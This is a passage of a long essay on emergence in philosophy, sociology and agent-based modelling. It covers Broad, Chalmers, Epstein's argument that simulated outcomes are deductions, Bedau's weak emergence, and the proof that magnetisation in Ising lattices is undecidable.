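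Hempel and Oppenheim did not quite eliminate Broad's question. If the chosen theory contains all the true laws about the parts, and the chosen attributes include everything the parts do alone or in other wholes, then whether a property is emergent no longer depends on when we ask. That is Broad's question, and his archangel could answer it.

### Patterns and surprises

Modellers of artificial societies needed a word for the patterns their simulations produced, and most had little interest in whether an ideal reasoner could have deduced them. In *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell describe a model whose agents gather sugar from a landscape, trade, fight and have children. They call "stable macroscopic patterns" emergent when these arise from the local interaction of agents. Their definition does not refer to what anyone knows, expects or can deduce.

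The 60-car jam is emergent in this sense, even though simple counting is enough to predict the 20 stationary cars. A queue among 40 cars presumably is not, because it soon disappears, although the drivers follow the same rule. Epstein later argued that agent-based modelling is incompatible with the emergentism of Broad's generation, so he did not use "emergent" in Broad's sense.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to separate the two traditions in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), revised in 2006 as *Strong and weak emergence*. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about that level. It is weakly emergent if it arises from the lower level and truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern that level. His example of weak emergence is the glider, a shape that travels across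 the grid of a cellular automaton, in which each cell switches on or off according to its neighbours. Gliders are unexpected given the rules, yet they follow from the rules and the starting grid.

The jam is weakly emergent for someone who assumes that every jam begins with an accident, but not for someone who has counted the empty spaces. Chalmers would probably accept this. In a note from 1990 that he attached to the 2002 paper, he wrote that "Emergence is a psychological property", which depends partly on what interests an observer and what the observer finds hard to deduce. In the same note he rejected the idea that a property is emergent whenever the whole has it and the parts do not, because filing cabinets and packs of cards would then have plenty of emergent properties.

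Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning, who knew every physical fact and every fact about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including the facts of economics. On this view, a society could be strongly emergent from physics only because its members are conscious, and it would not be strongly emergent from its members.

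Chalmers also describes an intermediate possibility, in which the laws of the parts and their starting state do not determine what happens next, because new principles take effect whenever the parts form certain large configurations. He regards this as a form of downward causation, an effect of the whole on its own parts. On the ring road, drivers would abandon their rule whenever a queue reached, say, 20 cars. In a computer model, this can happen only if the programmer writes it in, and it then becomes part of the rule. Chalmers finds the idea coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it, except possibly measurement in quantum mechanics.

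Philosophers define these adjectives differently. Mark Bedau, another philosopher, uses "weak emergence" for macro properties that can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. By his standard, the 20 stationary cars are not weakly emergent, because we can derive them by counting the spaces. Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses "Weak" for a kind of emergence that is real regardless of what anyone expects, but is compatible with the view that everything is physical.

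### Two camps of sociologists

In *Emergence in sociology* (2001), R. Keith Sawyer writes that sociologists have always had to explain in what sense groups, institutions and networks exist, since these are composed only of people. Many answered that social phenomena emerge from individuals, but Sawyer shows that they drew opposite conclusions from this idea.

The individualist emergentists include George Homans, James Coleman and Robert Axelrod. They accept that groups have properties that no member has, and hold that the members' actions and relations explain these properties. Homans thought general propositions of psychology were enough, such as that people tend to repeat actions that have brought them rewards. Coleman called system-level phenomena emergent when the individuals involved had neither intended nor predicted them. Axelrod, a political scientist who built agent-based models,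 used the term for the large-scale effects of agents who interact locally. He added that these effects are often surprising because the consequences of even simple interactions are hard to anticipate.

The collectivist emergentists include Margaret Archer and Roy Bhaskar, and their tradition goes back to Émile Durkheim. Durkheim compared society to bronze, which is hard although the copper and tin in it are soft. He took this to mean that social facts belong to society itself, and that sociologists should look for their causes in earlier social facts instead of in individual minds. Bhaskar argued that people are born into a society that already has a language, an economy and customs, so they can only maintain or change it, never create it from nothing.

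Archer gave the example of Cuba's literacy campaign after the revolution. The time needed to abolish illiteracy depends on the share of people who could read at the start. If every literate person teaches one other person to read each year, a country where half the people can read needs one year, and a country where one person in eight can read needs three. Today's teachers did not choose that starting point and cannot change it by working harder. Archer and Bhaskar concluded that social structures have causal powers of their own, which facts about individuals cannot fully explain.

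Homans and Archer could therefore agree that a jam is emergent and still disagree about whether the drivers explain it. Homans would say they do, and Archer would say they don't. Some of this disagreement is about classification. The 100 spaces, the 60 cars and their starting positions can be counted as facts about individuals and their relations, or as a structure in which the drivers find themselves. An agent-based modeller has to specify them either way, just as a model of the literacy campaign would include the number of people who can already read. But Archer and Bhaskar also claim that the structure does something that the people and their relations do not, and that claim remains in dispute however the facts are classified.

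### Is the word empty?

People use "emergent" in so many ways that some writers have concluded it means nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, made this complaint in his 2007 essay "The Futility of Emergence". Many people had told him that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. Yudkowsky argued that accepting this statement doesn't help anyone make new predictions about minds. He suggested deleting "emergent" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether they lose any information. He also objected that emergence, when people define it as behaviour that arises from the interaction of many simpler elements, covers everything larger than a quark. He did not object to the verb "emerges". He thought it was fine to say that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because physicists have a detailed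 model of those interactions.

DragonGod's LessWrong post *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* compares "emergent" with "recursive", a term for procedures that work by applying themselves to smaller versions of a problem. Someone who learns that a sorting method is recursive cannot yet write the program, but can rule out many programs. DragonGod argues that calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain similarly predicts that single neurons are not conscious at all, so evidence that they are would refute the claim.

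In the comments, a reader called gjm replied that this definition is too broad. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so weighing more than a kilogram would be as emergent as the ability to appreciate Mozart. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky's 2009 remark that people who defend the word offer "a different meaning every time".

Yudkowsky is right about the word "emergent" when it is used without a definition, and DragonGod is right that a person who defines it can make a testable claim with it. Suppose a driver stuck on a motorway says that the jam is emergent, in Epstein and Axtell's sense. This implies that ordinary driving produced the queue, without a crash or a closed lane, and the driver can check by looking for an obstruction at the front. The claim is informative because it rules out the usual explanation, but the driver can't infer from it how long the queue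 is or which way it will move. On the ring road, those answers came from the drivers' rule and the number of cars, and calling the jam emergent added nothing.

### Which definitions leave prediction open

The definitions also differ in what they imply about whether emergent properties can be predicted.

| Definition | Is the 60-car jam emergent? | Can an emergent property be predicted from the parts? |
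|---|---|---|
| Lewes: not a sum or difference of its components | Its backward drift may be | Not by adding; otherwise open |
| Broad: not deducible from the parts alone or in other wholes | No | No, by definition |
| Hempel and Oppenheim: not deducible from a stated theory and list of attributes | Depends on the list | Not from that theory and list, but perhaps from fuller ones |
| Epstein and Axtell: a stable large-scale pattern from local interaction | Yes | Open |
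| Chalmers, strong: not deducible even in principle | No | No, by definition |
| Chalmers, weak but not strong: unexpected but deducible | Yes, to anyone who did not expect it | In principle yes, by definition |

Under Broad's definition and Chalmers's definition of strong emergence, an emergent property cannot turn out to be predictable, because deducing it would show that it was never emergent. The only open question is whether any such properties exist. A property that Chalmers calls weakly but not strongly emergent is by definition deducible in principle, though a person may be unable to carry out the deduction.

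The sociologists' definitions are mostly about explanation, so they do not settle the matter. Coleman's comes closest to doing so, but he was writing about what the participants foresee. No driver on the ring intends or expects to be one of 20 stationary cars, but an observer who knows the number of cars and spaces can predict that there will be at least 20.

Epstein and Axtell's definition is the most useful for asking whether the rules of individuals predict emergent outcomes, because it allows the answer to differ between models. On the ring road, an observer can find the minimum number of stationary cars by subtraction, but in Heroes and Cowards, the lecturer had to run the program to find out that a mixed crowd could form a spiral.

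## If a model generates a pattern, has the pattern been deduced from the parts?

In his 1999 article, Joshua Epstein argued that every run of a computer program corresponds to a logical deduction, so whatever an agent-based model generates follows logically from what the modeller put in. Broad had defined emergent properties as ones that nobody could deduce from the parts. Epstein concluded that nothing grown in an agent-based model is emergent in Broad's sense, and that agent-based modelling is incompatible with the emergentism of the 1920s.

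### How a run works as a proof

Suppose the ring road has the same rule but only four spaces and two cars, which start in spaces 1 and 2. The front car moves into space 3, which is empty, while the other car waits. After one tick the cars are in spaces 1 and 3. Both now have an empty space ahead, so after two ticks they are in spaces 2 and 4. Anyone who accepts the rule and the starting positions has to accept this conclusion.

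Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, compares a model's starting state to a set of axioms. Each update is then an application of modus ponens, the inference from "x" and "if x then y" to "y". On this view, every state the model reaches is "literally a theorem".

In 1999 Epstein supported the point with a result from mathematical logic. For any program and any input, there is a sentence in a formal language that is logically valid (true under every interpretation of its terms) if and only if the program eventually halts on that input. In a traffic model, a modeller can make the program halt as soon as a jam forms. The sentence is then valid exactly when the chosen starting positions lead to a jam. Epstein also assumes the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that a simple abstract machine can carry out any computation. Nobody disputes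 this for ordinary computer programs.

Models that use random numbers are no exception. One common procedure multiplies the current number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by m:

x(n+1) = (a · x(n) + c) mod m

Suppose a pseudorandom number generator multiplies the previous number by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. These numbers follow from the seed by arithmetic, even though they look haphazard, so the seed is one more premise. A modeller who repeats a run with many seeds obtains what Epstein calls "a distribution of theorems".

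A gap remains between statements about individuals and statements about a group. Epstein pointed out that people deduce propositions, not properties. If a theory of oxygen and hydrogen does not contain the word "translucent", nobody can derive from it that water is translucent. He thought many supposedly emergent properties were underivable only because the theory lacked the words for them.

His 2005 paper gives a way to close the gap for finite populations. Suppose three people, A, B and C, share six units of wealth, and the pattern to explain is a 3:2:1 split. Six arrangements fit, because any of the three can be the richest and either of the others can come second. "Wealth is split 3:2:1" means that one of these six holds, so a run that ends in any of them counts as a deduction of the pattern. The same method would work for a spiral in Heroes and Cowards, but someone would first have to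 specify which arrangements of players count as a spiral.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Epstein wrote his argument in logical notation. Cx means that property x is emergent in the classical sense, Dx that it is deducible, Ex that somebody has explained it, and Gx that somebody has generated it in a model. ∀x means "for every property x", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

| Source | In symbols | In words |
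|---|---|---|
| Broad | ∀x (Cx → ¬Dx) | No emergent property is deducible |
| Samuel Alexander | ∀x (Cx → ¬Ex) | No emergent property has an explanation |
| Epstein's motto | ∀x (¬Gx → ¬Ex) | If nobody has generated a property, nobody has explained it |
| The theorem of logic | ∀x (Gx → Dx) | Whatever a model generates is deducible |

The main inference uses only Broad's premise and the theorem. Suppose that a model has generated x. By the theorem, x is deducible. By Broad's premise, if x were emergent it would not be deducible. So x is not emergent:

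∀x (Gx → ¬Cx)

This does not show that nothing is emergent. A property that no model has generated might still be.

Epstein adds in a note that Alexander's premise, that emergent qualities have no explanation, follows from the other three. If x is emergent, it is not deducible (Broad's definition), so no model has generated it, and therefore nobody has explained it (Epstein's motto). Epstein himself thought the doctrine that some properties are unexplainable in principle stifled research and had no empirical support.

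### "If you didn't grow it"

Epstein's full motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". He was objecting to how researchers in economics and game theory often explain a social pattern by proving that it is an equilibrium, a state in which no individual has a reason to change their behavior if no one else does. Such a proof may explain why a society stays in that state, but it doesn't show how people could have reached it.

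Some proofs show that an equilibrium exists without identifying it, for example by assuming that none exists and deriving a contradiction. Economists have also proved that economies of a certain kind have an odd number of equilibria, without showing how to compute them. These proofs are deductions, but they don't generate the equilibria, so the theorem Gx → Dx does not hold in reverse.

Epstein also denied that generating a pattern is enough to explain it. The mathematician Michael Barnsley devised a procedure that draws a convincing black spleenwort fern, but it draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how a fern grows. Artificial Anasazi might reach the right settlements by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, but nobody would accept that as an explanation. Generative sufficiency, meaning that a given microspecification has been shown to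 produce a given pattern, makes the microspecification only a candidate explanation. Researchers need other evidence to choose between rival candidates.

In 1999 Epstein applied the motto only to the formation of large-scale regularities. By 2005 he had shortened it to "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", which is easier to attack. Daniel Little's *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) offers a counterexample in the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on technological disasters, which Perrow explained by the properties of organisations. Researchers in this tradition work backwards from a failure to its causes and compare a small number of cases. They can test the claim that operator error is usually to blame without a simulation. Caterina Marchionni and Petri Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, also call the motto overstated, since social scientists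 presumably explained some things before they had agent-based models.

These objections are convincing against the shorter motto, but they do not affect the argument about emergence, which never uses it. The motto is also a poor guide to prediction, because an observer can predict the minimum number of stationary cars on the ring road by subtraction, without growing the pattern in a simulation.

### What counts as the bee?

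Epstein imagines an emergentist who claims that no description of the individual bee can ever explain the hive. Epstein thinks a description of the bee must include its rules for interacting with other bees, because those rules are part of what makes it a bee, just as his relationships with family and friends are part of what makes him who he is. A model that describes the bee correctly in this sense will also produce the hive.

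For this reason Epstein calls agent-based modelling reductionist. The emergentists held that the parts cannot explain the whole, whereas modellers consider the whole explained once they show that the parts are sufficient to generate it. Epstein notes that he does not mean reducing one theory to another, as physicists do when they derive the laws of heat from the statistics of molecules. He lists Anderson's article among the works on that kind of reduction.

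The bee example shows a weakness in the formal argument. Broad claimed that nobody could deduce an emergent property from studying the parts alone or in other wholes. The theorem of logic concerns deduction from a program and its input, which already include the rules of interaction, the order of action and the starting state. The argument's conclusion does not follow, because "deducible" has a different meaning in Broad's premise than in the theorem.

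Epstein's argument needs the further premise that a researcher could discover every rule in the program by studying the agents alone or in other groups. This is true of the ring road, but not of a variant in which drivers abandon their rule in queues of 20 cars or more. Every run of that variant would still be a deduction, but a researcher who had watched drivers only in shorter queues could not deduce what happens in a long one. The long queue's behaviour would be both generated in a model and emergent in Broad's sense.

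Epstein comes close to ruling out this possibility by definition. He suggests that "the bee" might be defined as whatever makes a hive when combined with others of its kind. Any correct description of a bee would then yield a hive, but only because the definition already includes the hive. Grelling's treatment of the properties of hydrogen has the same flaw.

How modellers work is more informative than this definition. They write rules for how a bee reacts to its immediate surroundings, without mentioning a hive, and run the program to see whether a hive forms. If one does, they have shown that at least one set of such rules can produce a hive.

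Epstein observes that the agents in these models are not always individual humans. In the Anasazi model they are households, and in Robert Axelrod's model of alliances in the Second World War they are seventeen nations. Deriving the alliances from rules for nations doesn't show that they follow from rules for people. In *Non-generative social facts* (2016), Little gives the example of an advertising campaign, which he regards as the product of several interacting organisations and not of the prior states of individuals. A modeller could make those organisations the agents and deduce the campaign from their rules. Epstein would be right that the model deduces the campaign from its parts, but Little could still be right that the campaign isn't the product of individuals' prior states.

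### One run is one theorem

A run proves a result only for one starting state, one order of action and one random seed. Epstein makes this point in his list of the method's weaknesses, writing that pressing "Go" and watching the screen solves nothing, just as an evening at the casino does not solve the mathematical problem of how likely a gambler is to go broke.

Sixty identical cars can occupy 100 spaces in about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways. Each run covers only its starting arrangement and those that follow from it, so even a million runs would leave nearly all the arrangements untried. Like a run, the subtraction argument is a deduction from the rule, but its conclusion holds for every arrangement.

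The order of action can matter as much as the starting state. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Martin Nowak and Robert May (1992) studied the game on a grid and found that cooperation could persist when agents played against their neighbours. When Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance (1993) changed the model so that agents no longer all updated at the same moment, everybody ended up defecting. Epstein reports this as a warning, though he had also built a model in which cooperation can survive without simultaneous updating. Similarly, Little points out in *Social generativity and complexity* (2018) that the properties of a cake depend on both its ingredients and the order of the cook's steps.

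Modellers get round the problem by running a model many times with different settings and looking for regularities. Epstein calls this induction over a sample of theorems. The result of each run is certain, but a generalisation from a thousand runs to all possible runs is not. In a note to the 1999 article, Epstein concedes that a generative explanation meets Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that a scientific explanation be deductive, but not their requirement that it contain general laws.

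Marchionni and Ylikoski call a successful run a "proof of possibility", because it shows that the assumptions can produce the pattern. To learn which assumptions are responsible, they argue, the modeller has to vary them systematically. They endorse an amended motto from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it." Marchionni and Ylikoski's example is a model by Alan Kirman and Nicolaas Vriend of the Marseille fish market, where buyers are loyal to particular sellers and prices differ between sellers, even though the same people meet there every day. The simulated market reproduced both facts, but the modellers varied only one condition, so Marchionni and Ylikoski think its value as an explanation remains an open question.

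### Why the modeller can still be surprised

In the same 1999 article, Epstein writes that even perfect knowledge of individuals' decision rules does not always let us predict large-scale structure: "We get macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge." This seems to contradict the article's main argument, because if everything a model generates is deducible, it may seem odd that anyone is surprised.

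The two statements are consistent, partly because they start from different premises. The pattern surprises someone who knows the individuals' decision rules, but deducing it also requires the starting state, the network and the order of action. Someone who knows only the formulas in Heroes and Cowards lacks premises that the program includes.

The other reason is that even a person who has the full microspecification may not have drawn every conclusion that follows from it. The clues of a sudoku fix every digit in the grid, but nobody sees the finished grid just by reading the clues. A result can therefore be deducible from the premises and still surprise someone who hasn't worked it out. Epstein and Axtell made this point in 1996 when they asked "Surprising to whom?" in objecting to the use of "emergent" to mean "surprising."

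Epstein accused the classical emergentists of confusing explanation with prediction. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not predict when they will occur, and electrostatics explains lightning but does not predict where it will strike. He concluded that a phenomenon may be explainable even if it is unpredictable. The charge is fairer to Alexander, who said that emergent qualities admit no explanation, than to Broad. Broad imagined an archangel who could do any calculation, so his argument did not depend on the calculations being difficult.

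Earthquakes are an imperfect comparison for models, though, because geologists lack detailed measurements of the rock deep underground. A modeller can look up every fact about the artificial society, so if they cannot predict the outcome, only the calculation is missing.

Every agent-based model has equivalent equations, but this does not help much in deducing the pattern from the parts. Epstein (2005) points out that any program is equivalent to a set of recursive functions, which compute each state from the one before. In practice these may be so complicated that most people would not recognise them as a model of a society. They also describe the same procedure in another notation, so writing them down does not by itself save any steps. Some models do have equations that a person can solve directly, and Axtell (2000) remarks in *Why Agents?* that the agent model is then merely a tool for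 presenting results.

### From the program to a society

The economist John B. Davis, in *Agent-Based Modeling's Open Methodology Approach*, thinks that Epstein gave up emergence too easily. Davis contrasts a "closed" methodology, with fixed standards of deduction and induction, with an "open" one, in which the standards for a good explanation change as methods do. He considers agent-based modelling open because modellers keep adjusting their rules and asking what might produce a pattern of interest. He accepts that every computation can be represented as a deduction, but says that this happens after the simulation has succeeded. He argues that so much outside the program has gone into building and interpreting it that its large-scale regularities probably cannot be deduced from the microspecification.

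A pattern can follow from a model's rules even if the modeller adjusted the rules to produce it, just as a theorem follows from its axioms even if a mathematician tried many sets before finding one that yields it. But Davis is right that deducing a pattern the modeller was aiming for is a much smaller achievement than forecasting one.

Davis also argues that social science changes its own subject. People may learn from a model that their mild preferences lead to segregation, dislike the result and behave differently, so the model's rules no longer describe them. He takes this as support for strong emergence, because deduction needs stable assumptions. This is certainly a problem for forecasts, but a modeller could write agents who react to published forecasts, and each run of that program would still be a deduction.

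In *Generativism*, Little argues that modellers include only a few simplified causes, and that adding detail about individuals sometimes changes the large-scale result. Generating unrest in a model therefore doesn't show how real unrest arose. He also complains that the models leave out central coordination, such as a choir or the audit of a large corporation needs. Many of them do, but Epstein did not strictly require models to lack a central controller, and the theorem applies to any program, including one with such a controller.

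Little's *Reduction and generativeness* (2016) draws a useful distinction between generating a social fact and reducing it. That individuals generate a fact is a claim about the world, whereas a fact is reducible only if somebody could derive it from a theory of individuals. Individuals can therefore generate a fact even if no adequate theory exists or the calculation is too long to carry out. The distinction nearly disappears inside an agent-based model, because the program is a complete theory of its agents, but it remains in a real society because nobody has a full microspecification of a town.

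Little rejects strong emergence anyway. In *Generativity and emergence*, he calls it "flatly irrational" and asks what strongly emergent properties could depend on, if not individuals and their relations. Broad's answer was that they do depend on the parts, but through a law that nobody could discover by studying the parts elsewhere. Little prefers the position of the economist Herbert Simon, whom he quotes in *Emergentism and generationism*. Simon accepted "reductionism in principle" but allowed that computing the properties of the whole from those of the parts is often not feasible.

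For models, Epstein's argument supports the "in principle" half of Simon's position. Every state that a model reaches can be deduced from its full microspecification, so no pattern in the model is strongly emergent from that microspecification. In Anderson's terms, constructionism holds inside a model, at least in the sense that a derivation always exists. A model that reproduces a real pattern also shows that the pattern could have arisen without strong emergence. The population collapse in the Anasazi model can be deduced from the model's rules, but archaeologists would still have to find out whether real households followed them.

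## Why can complete knowledge of the rules still leave no shortcut?

Everything that happens in an agent-based model follows from its full microspecification, but there may be no quicker way to find out what happens than to run the model. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau calls a macro property weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule governing the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation".

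Simulation here means applying the rule to every part, applying it again to the result, and repeating this until the time we want to predict. The work grows in proportion to how far ahead that time is. An ideal pendulum is much easier to predict because it has a formula. If it swings with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, its position at time t is A cos(ωt), which takes no more work to calculate for next year than for the next second. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, contrasts the pendulum with a pinball machine. Engineers know the mechanics of pinball, but nobody has a formula for where the ball will be.

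### Three cells and five cells

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised. Its cells lie on an endless square grid, and each cell is either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells update at once by two rules:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
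- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Suppose three living cells form a vertical line. The top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells immediately to its left and right touch all three living cells, so they come alive, and no other dead cell touches more than two. The line is now horizontal, and by the same reasoning the next step makes it vertical again. The line is vertical after every even number of steps, so we know it will be vertical after a million steps without working through them.

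Adding two more cells to the vertical line, one to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell, makes a shape called the R pentomino. Working by hand, we get six living cells after one step and seven after two, with no sign of a repeating cycle. On a computer, the shape spreads, scatters debris and throws off gliders until it settles down after 1,103 steps. Apart from the escaped gliders, what remains fits into 51 by 109 cells. Bedau asked whether the R pentomino would grow for ever, as some patterns do. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run the game.

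Some rules about neighbours do leave a shortcut. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* uses for comparison a rule called Spreading Life, under which a dead cell comes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and no cell ever dies. A single living cell grows into a solid square of (2t + 1)² living cells after t steps.

Bedau also tried a small change to Conway's rules, called 2-2 Life. A cell, whether living or dead, is alive at the next step if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now, and dead otherwise. Almost every starting pattern grows into a spreading, chaotic "slime". Bedau learned this by watching runs, and he held that nobody could derive the growth from the rule without simulation.

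For some starting patterns, though, we can prove without simulation that the slime will spread forever. Suppose the topmost living row has exactly two living cells, side by side. In the row above, the two cells directly over the pair each touch both of them and come alive, while the cells on either side touch only one and stay dead. The new top row is therefore also a single pair, and the same thing happens at every later step. After t steps the pattern reaches exactly t rows higher, however chaotic it is underneath. This doesn't tell us how many cells will be alive, which is what Bedau meant by growth, but it shows that a system can need simulation for one macro property and not for another.

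### Is the limit in the system or in us?

One objection is that "only by simulation" just means nobody has found a shortcut. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Jessica Wilson and others make a similar argument, that a definition based on what nobody can derive describes our knowledge rather than the world.

Bedau replies that weak emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anybody has found it. If someone discovered one tomorrow, the property would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. He imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that works many orders of magnitude faster than any human and never makes a mistake. It would finish sooner than we would but still have to go through every step. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, argues that weak emergence consists in a complicated network of local causes, which exists whether or not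 anyone tries to explain it.

This reply clarifies the definition but doesn't show that anything satisfies it. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that predicting the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, though he thinks the claim has good empirical support. Much of that support is that nobody has found a shortcut, which is partly evidence about our ability to find one.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram had already proposed a similar idea, computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its state after t steps with substantially less computation than running all t steps. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible. He gave no general proof, and Tabatabaei Ghomi complains that he did not say exactly what counts as a step of computation.

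For a single pattern, it is hard to say what a proof that no shortcut exists should show, because anyone who has run the R pentomino once can remember the answer. Computer scientists avoid this problem by asking how fast the work grows across a whole family of cases as the cases get bigger. In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, Huneman (2008) uses a theorem of this kind to argue that the difference between processes with and without shortcuts is objective.

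Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved a theorem about a population of simple machines. At each time step, every machine updates its state based on a signal, 0 or 1, that all of them receive. A global rule sets the signal according to how many machines are in each state, much as people might react to a published head count. If the global rule treats all the states alike, a fast method predicts the population at any future time T. If the rule singles out particular states, for example by counting the machines in state A, the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

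The difficulty lies in predicting the distant future. Writing down "one million" takes seven digits, but simulating one million ticks takes a million steps, and each extra digit multiplies the steps by ten. Nearly all computer scientists believe, without proof, that no method can solve every PSPACE-complete problem in a time that grows only as a power of the length of the question. Even if they are right, a method might be ten times faster than simulation, or work well in most cases. Buss and his colleagues wrote only that there "seems to be" no better method than simulating.

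Huneman also says that only the process that generates a pattern can be emergent in the first instance, because the same pattern can come from processes that have a predictive shortcut and from processes that don't. Suppose black and white cells swap colours at every tick because of a simple rule. We can predict any future state by checking whether the number of ticks is odd or even. A complicated model of how local norms spread through a network can produce the same blinking pattern, but Huneman thinks that model has no such shortcut.

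Joshua Epstein argues that nothing grown in a model is emergent in Broad's sense, because every outcome can be deduced by letting the agents follow their rules. Huneman agrees that every outcome can be deduced this way, but replies that there may still be no way to deduce a later state of the whole from an earlier one without going through the agents' individual steps.

### A magnet that can run any program

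A proof from physics goes further, because it concerns questions that no algorithm can answer at all. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, set out to strengthen Anderson's claim, and chose a simple model of a magnet called the Ising lattice. It is a grid of "spins", each with the value 0 or 1. Each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours. The energy of the whole lattice is

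H = Σ c(x, y) s(x) s(y) + Σ M(x) s(x)

where s(x) is the spin at position x, c(x, y) is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M(x) is the external magnetic field at x. The ground state is the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues considered lattices that repeat the same block of interactions without end, so that a short list describes an infinite magnet. The macro property they cared about most was magnetisation, the proportion of spins that are 1.

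Suppose two neighbouring spins, each 0 or 1, have the energy s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂. This equals 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so in the lowest-energy state, or ground state, the second spin copies the first. If we reverse the signs, the second spin is instead the opposite of the first in the ground state. By combining such interactions in larger blocks, Gu and colleagues could represent any logical function. A magnetic field fixes the input on one edge of a block, and in the ground state the spins on the opposite edge hold the correct output.

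Gu and colleagues encoded a one-dimensional cellular automaton in the magnet. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each of which updates according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They tiled the lattice with blocks that calculate the update rule, blocks that copy a cell's state three ways (because three cells need it for the next step), and blocks that let signals cross. The top layer of the magnet holds the automaton's starting state and each layer below holds the state one step later, so the ground state records the automaton's complete history.

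A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Some cellular automata, including the Game of Life and the one-dimensional Rule 110, can do any computation that a Turing machine can, if they start in the right state. So for every program and input, there is a magnet whose ground state contains the whole run of the program.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

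Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program squares its input. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input if and only if P stops, so a reliable test for squaring would also tell us whether P stops.

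Gu and colleagues then needed a macro property that depends on what the program does. They used the automaton's "prosperity", the proportion of its cells that are alive, averaged over all time. A computation's result can affect how many gliders remain, and gliders can set off unlimited growth, so no algorithm can calculate the prosperity in every case.

But the magnet also contains wiring spins, which could hide the prosperity when we average over everything. Gu and colleagues therefore replaced the copying blocks with "magnifier" blocks, which also copy a cell's state but contain a large area of spins that are all 1 if the cell is alive and all 0 if it is dead. If the magnifiers make up 99% of the magnet, the magnetisation is within one percentage point of the prosperity, and bigger magnifiers bring the two closer. We could therefore use a method that always gave the magnetisation to work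 out what arbitrary programs do, so no such method can exist. Using other magnifiers, Gu and colleagues proved the same for several other averages, including how closely nearby spins agree.

### What the proof covers

Magnetisation in these magnets is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every magnet in the class. Many are still easy to solve. For example, if every interaction favours matching spins and a field favours 1, every spin in the ground state is 1, so the magnetisation is 1. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many periodic Ising lattices are soluble, but suggest that the three-dimensional Ising model, which had no known exact solution when they wrote, may have none at all. Their theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies to the class as a whole and not to that model in particular.

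They do conclude that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is at least one individual magnet whose magnetisation nobody can prove from them. If every magnet's magnetisation could be proved, an algorithm could find it by checking every possible proof in turn, and no such algorithm exists. The argument doesn't identify which magnet it is.

The interactions and the field on the edge still determine the ground state completely, and we can work out any particular spin by running the automaton down to its layer. Only the average over the infinite magnet cannot be computed. Gu and colleagues write that "standard notions of reductionism" fail here, but their argument counts against what Anderson called constructionism, not reductionism, because the parts determine the whole.

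Real magnets are finite, and Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists would call the behaviour of a finite system computable. A magnet with N spins has 2<sup>N</sup> arrangements, and a computer could in principle check the energy of each. They reply that physicists need the infinite limit, which Anderson also relied on, to make sense of phase transitions even in real materials. This is a good defence of the theorem's relevance to physical theory, but it doesn't show that any finite object is unpredictable, and most social models don't need the infinite limit.

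### Finite societies and long waits

A deterministic model with finitely many possible states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. The Game of Life on a 10 by 10 grid that wraps round at the edges has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, possible states. Any question about its future, such as whether life will die out, is therefore decidable, because we can run the game until it repeats. Most starting states would repeat fairly soon, but this argument alone guarantees an answer only within 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

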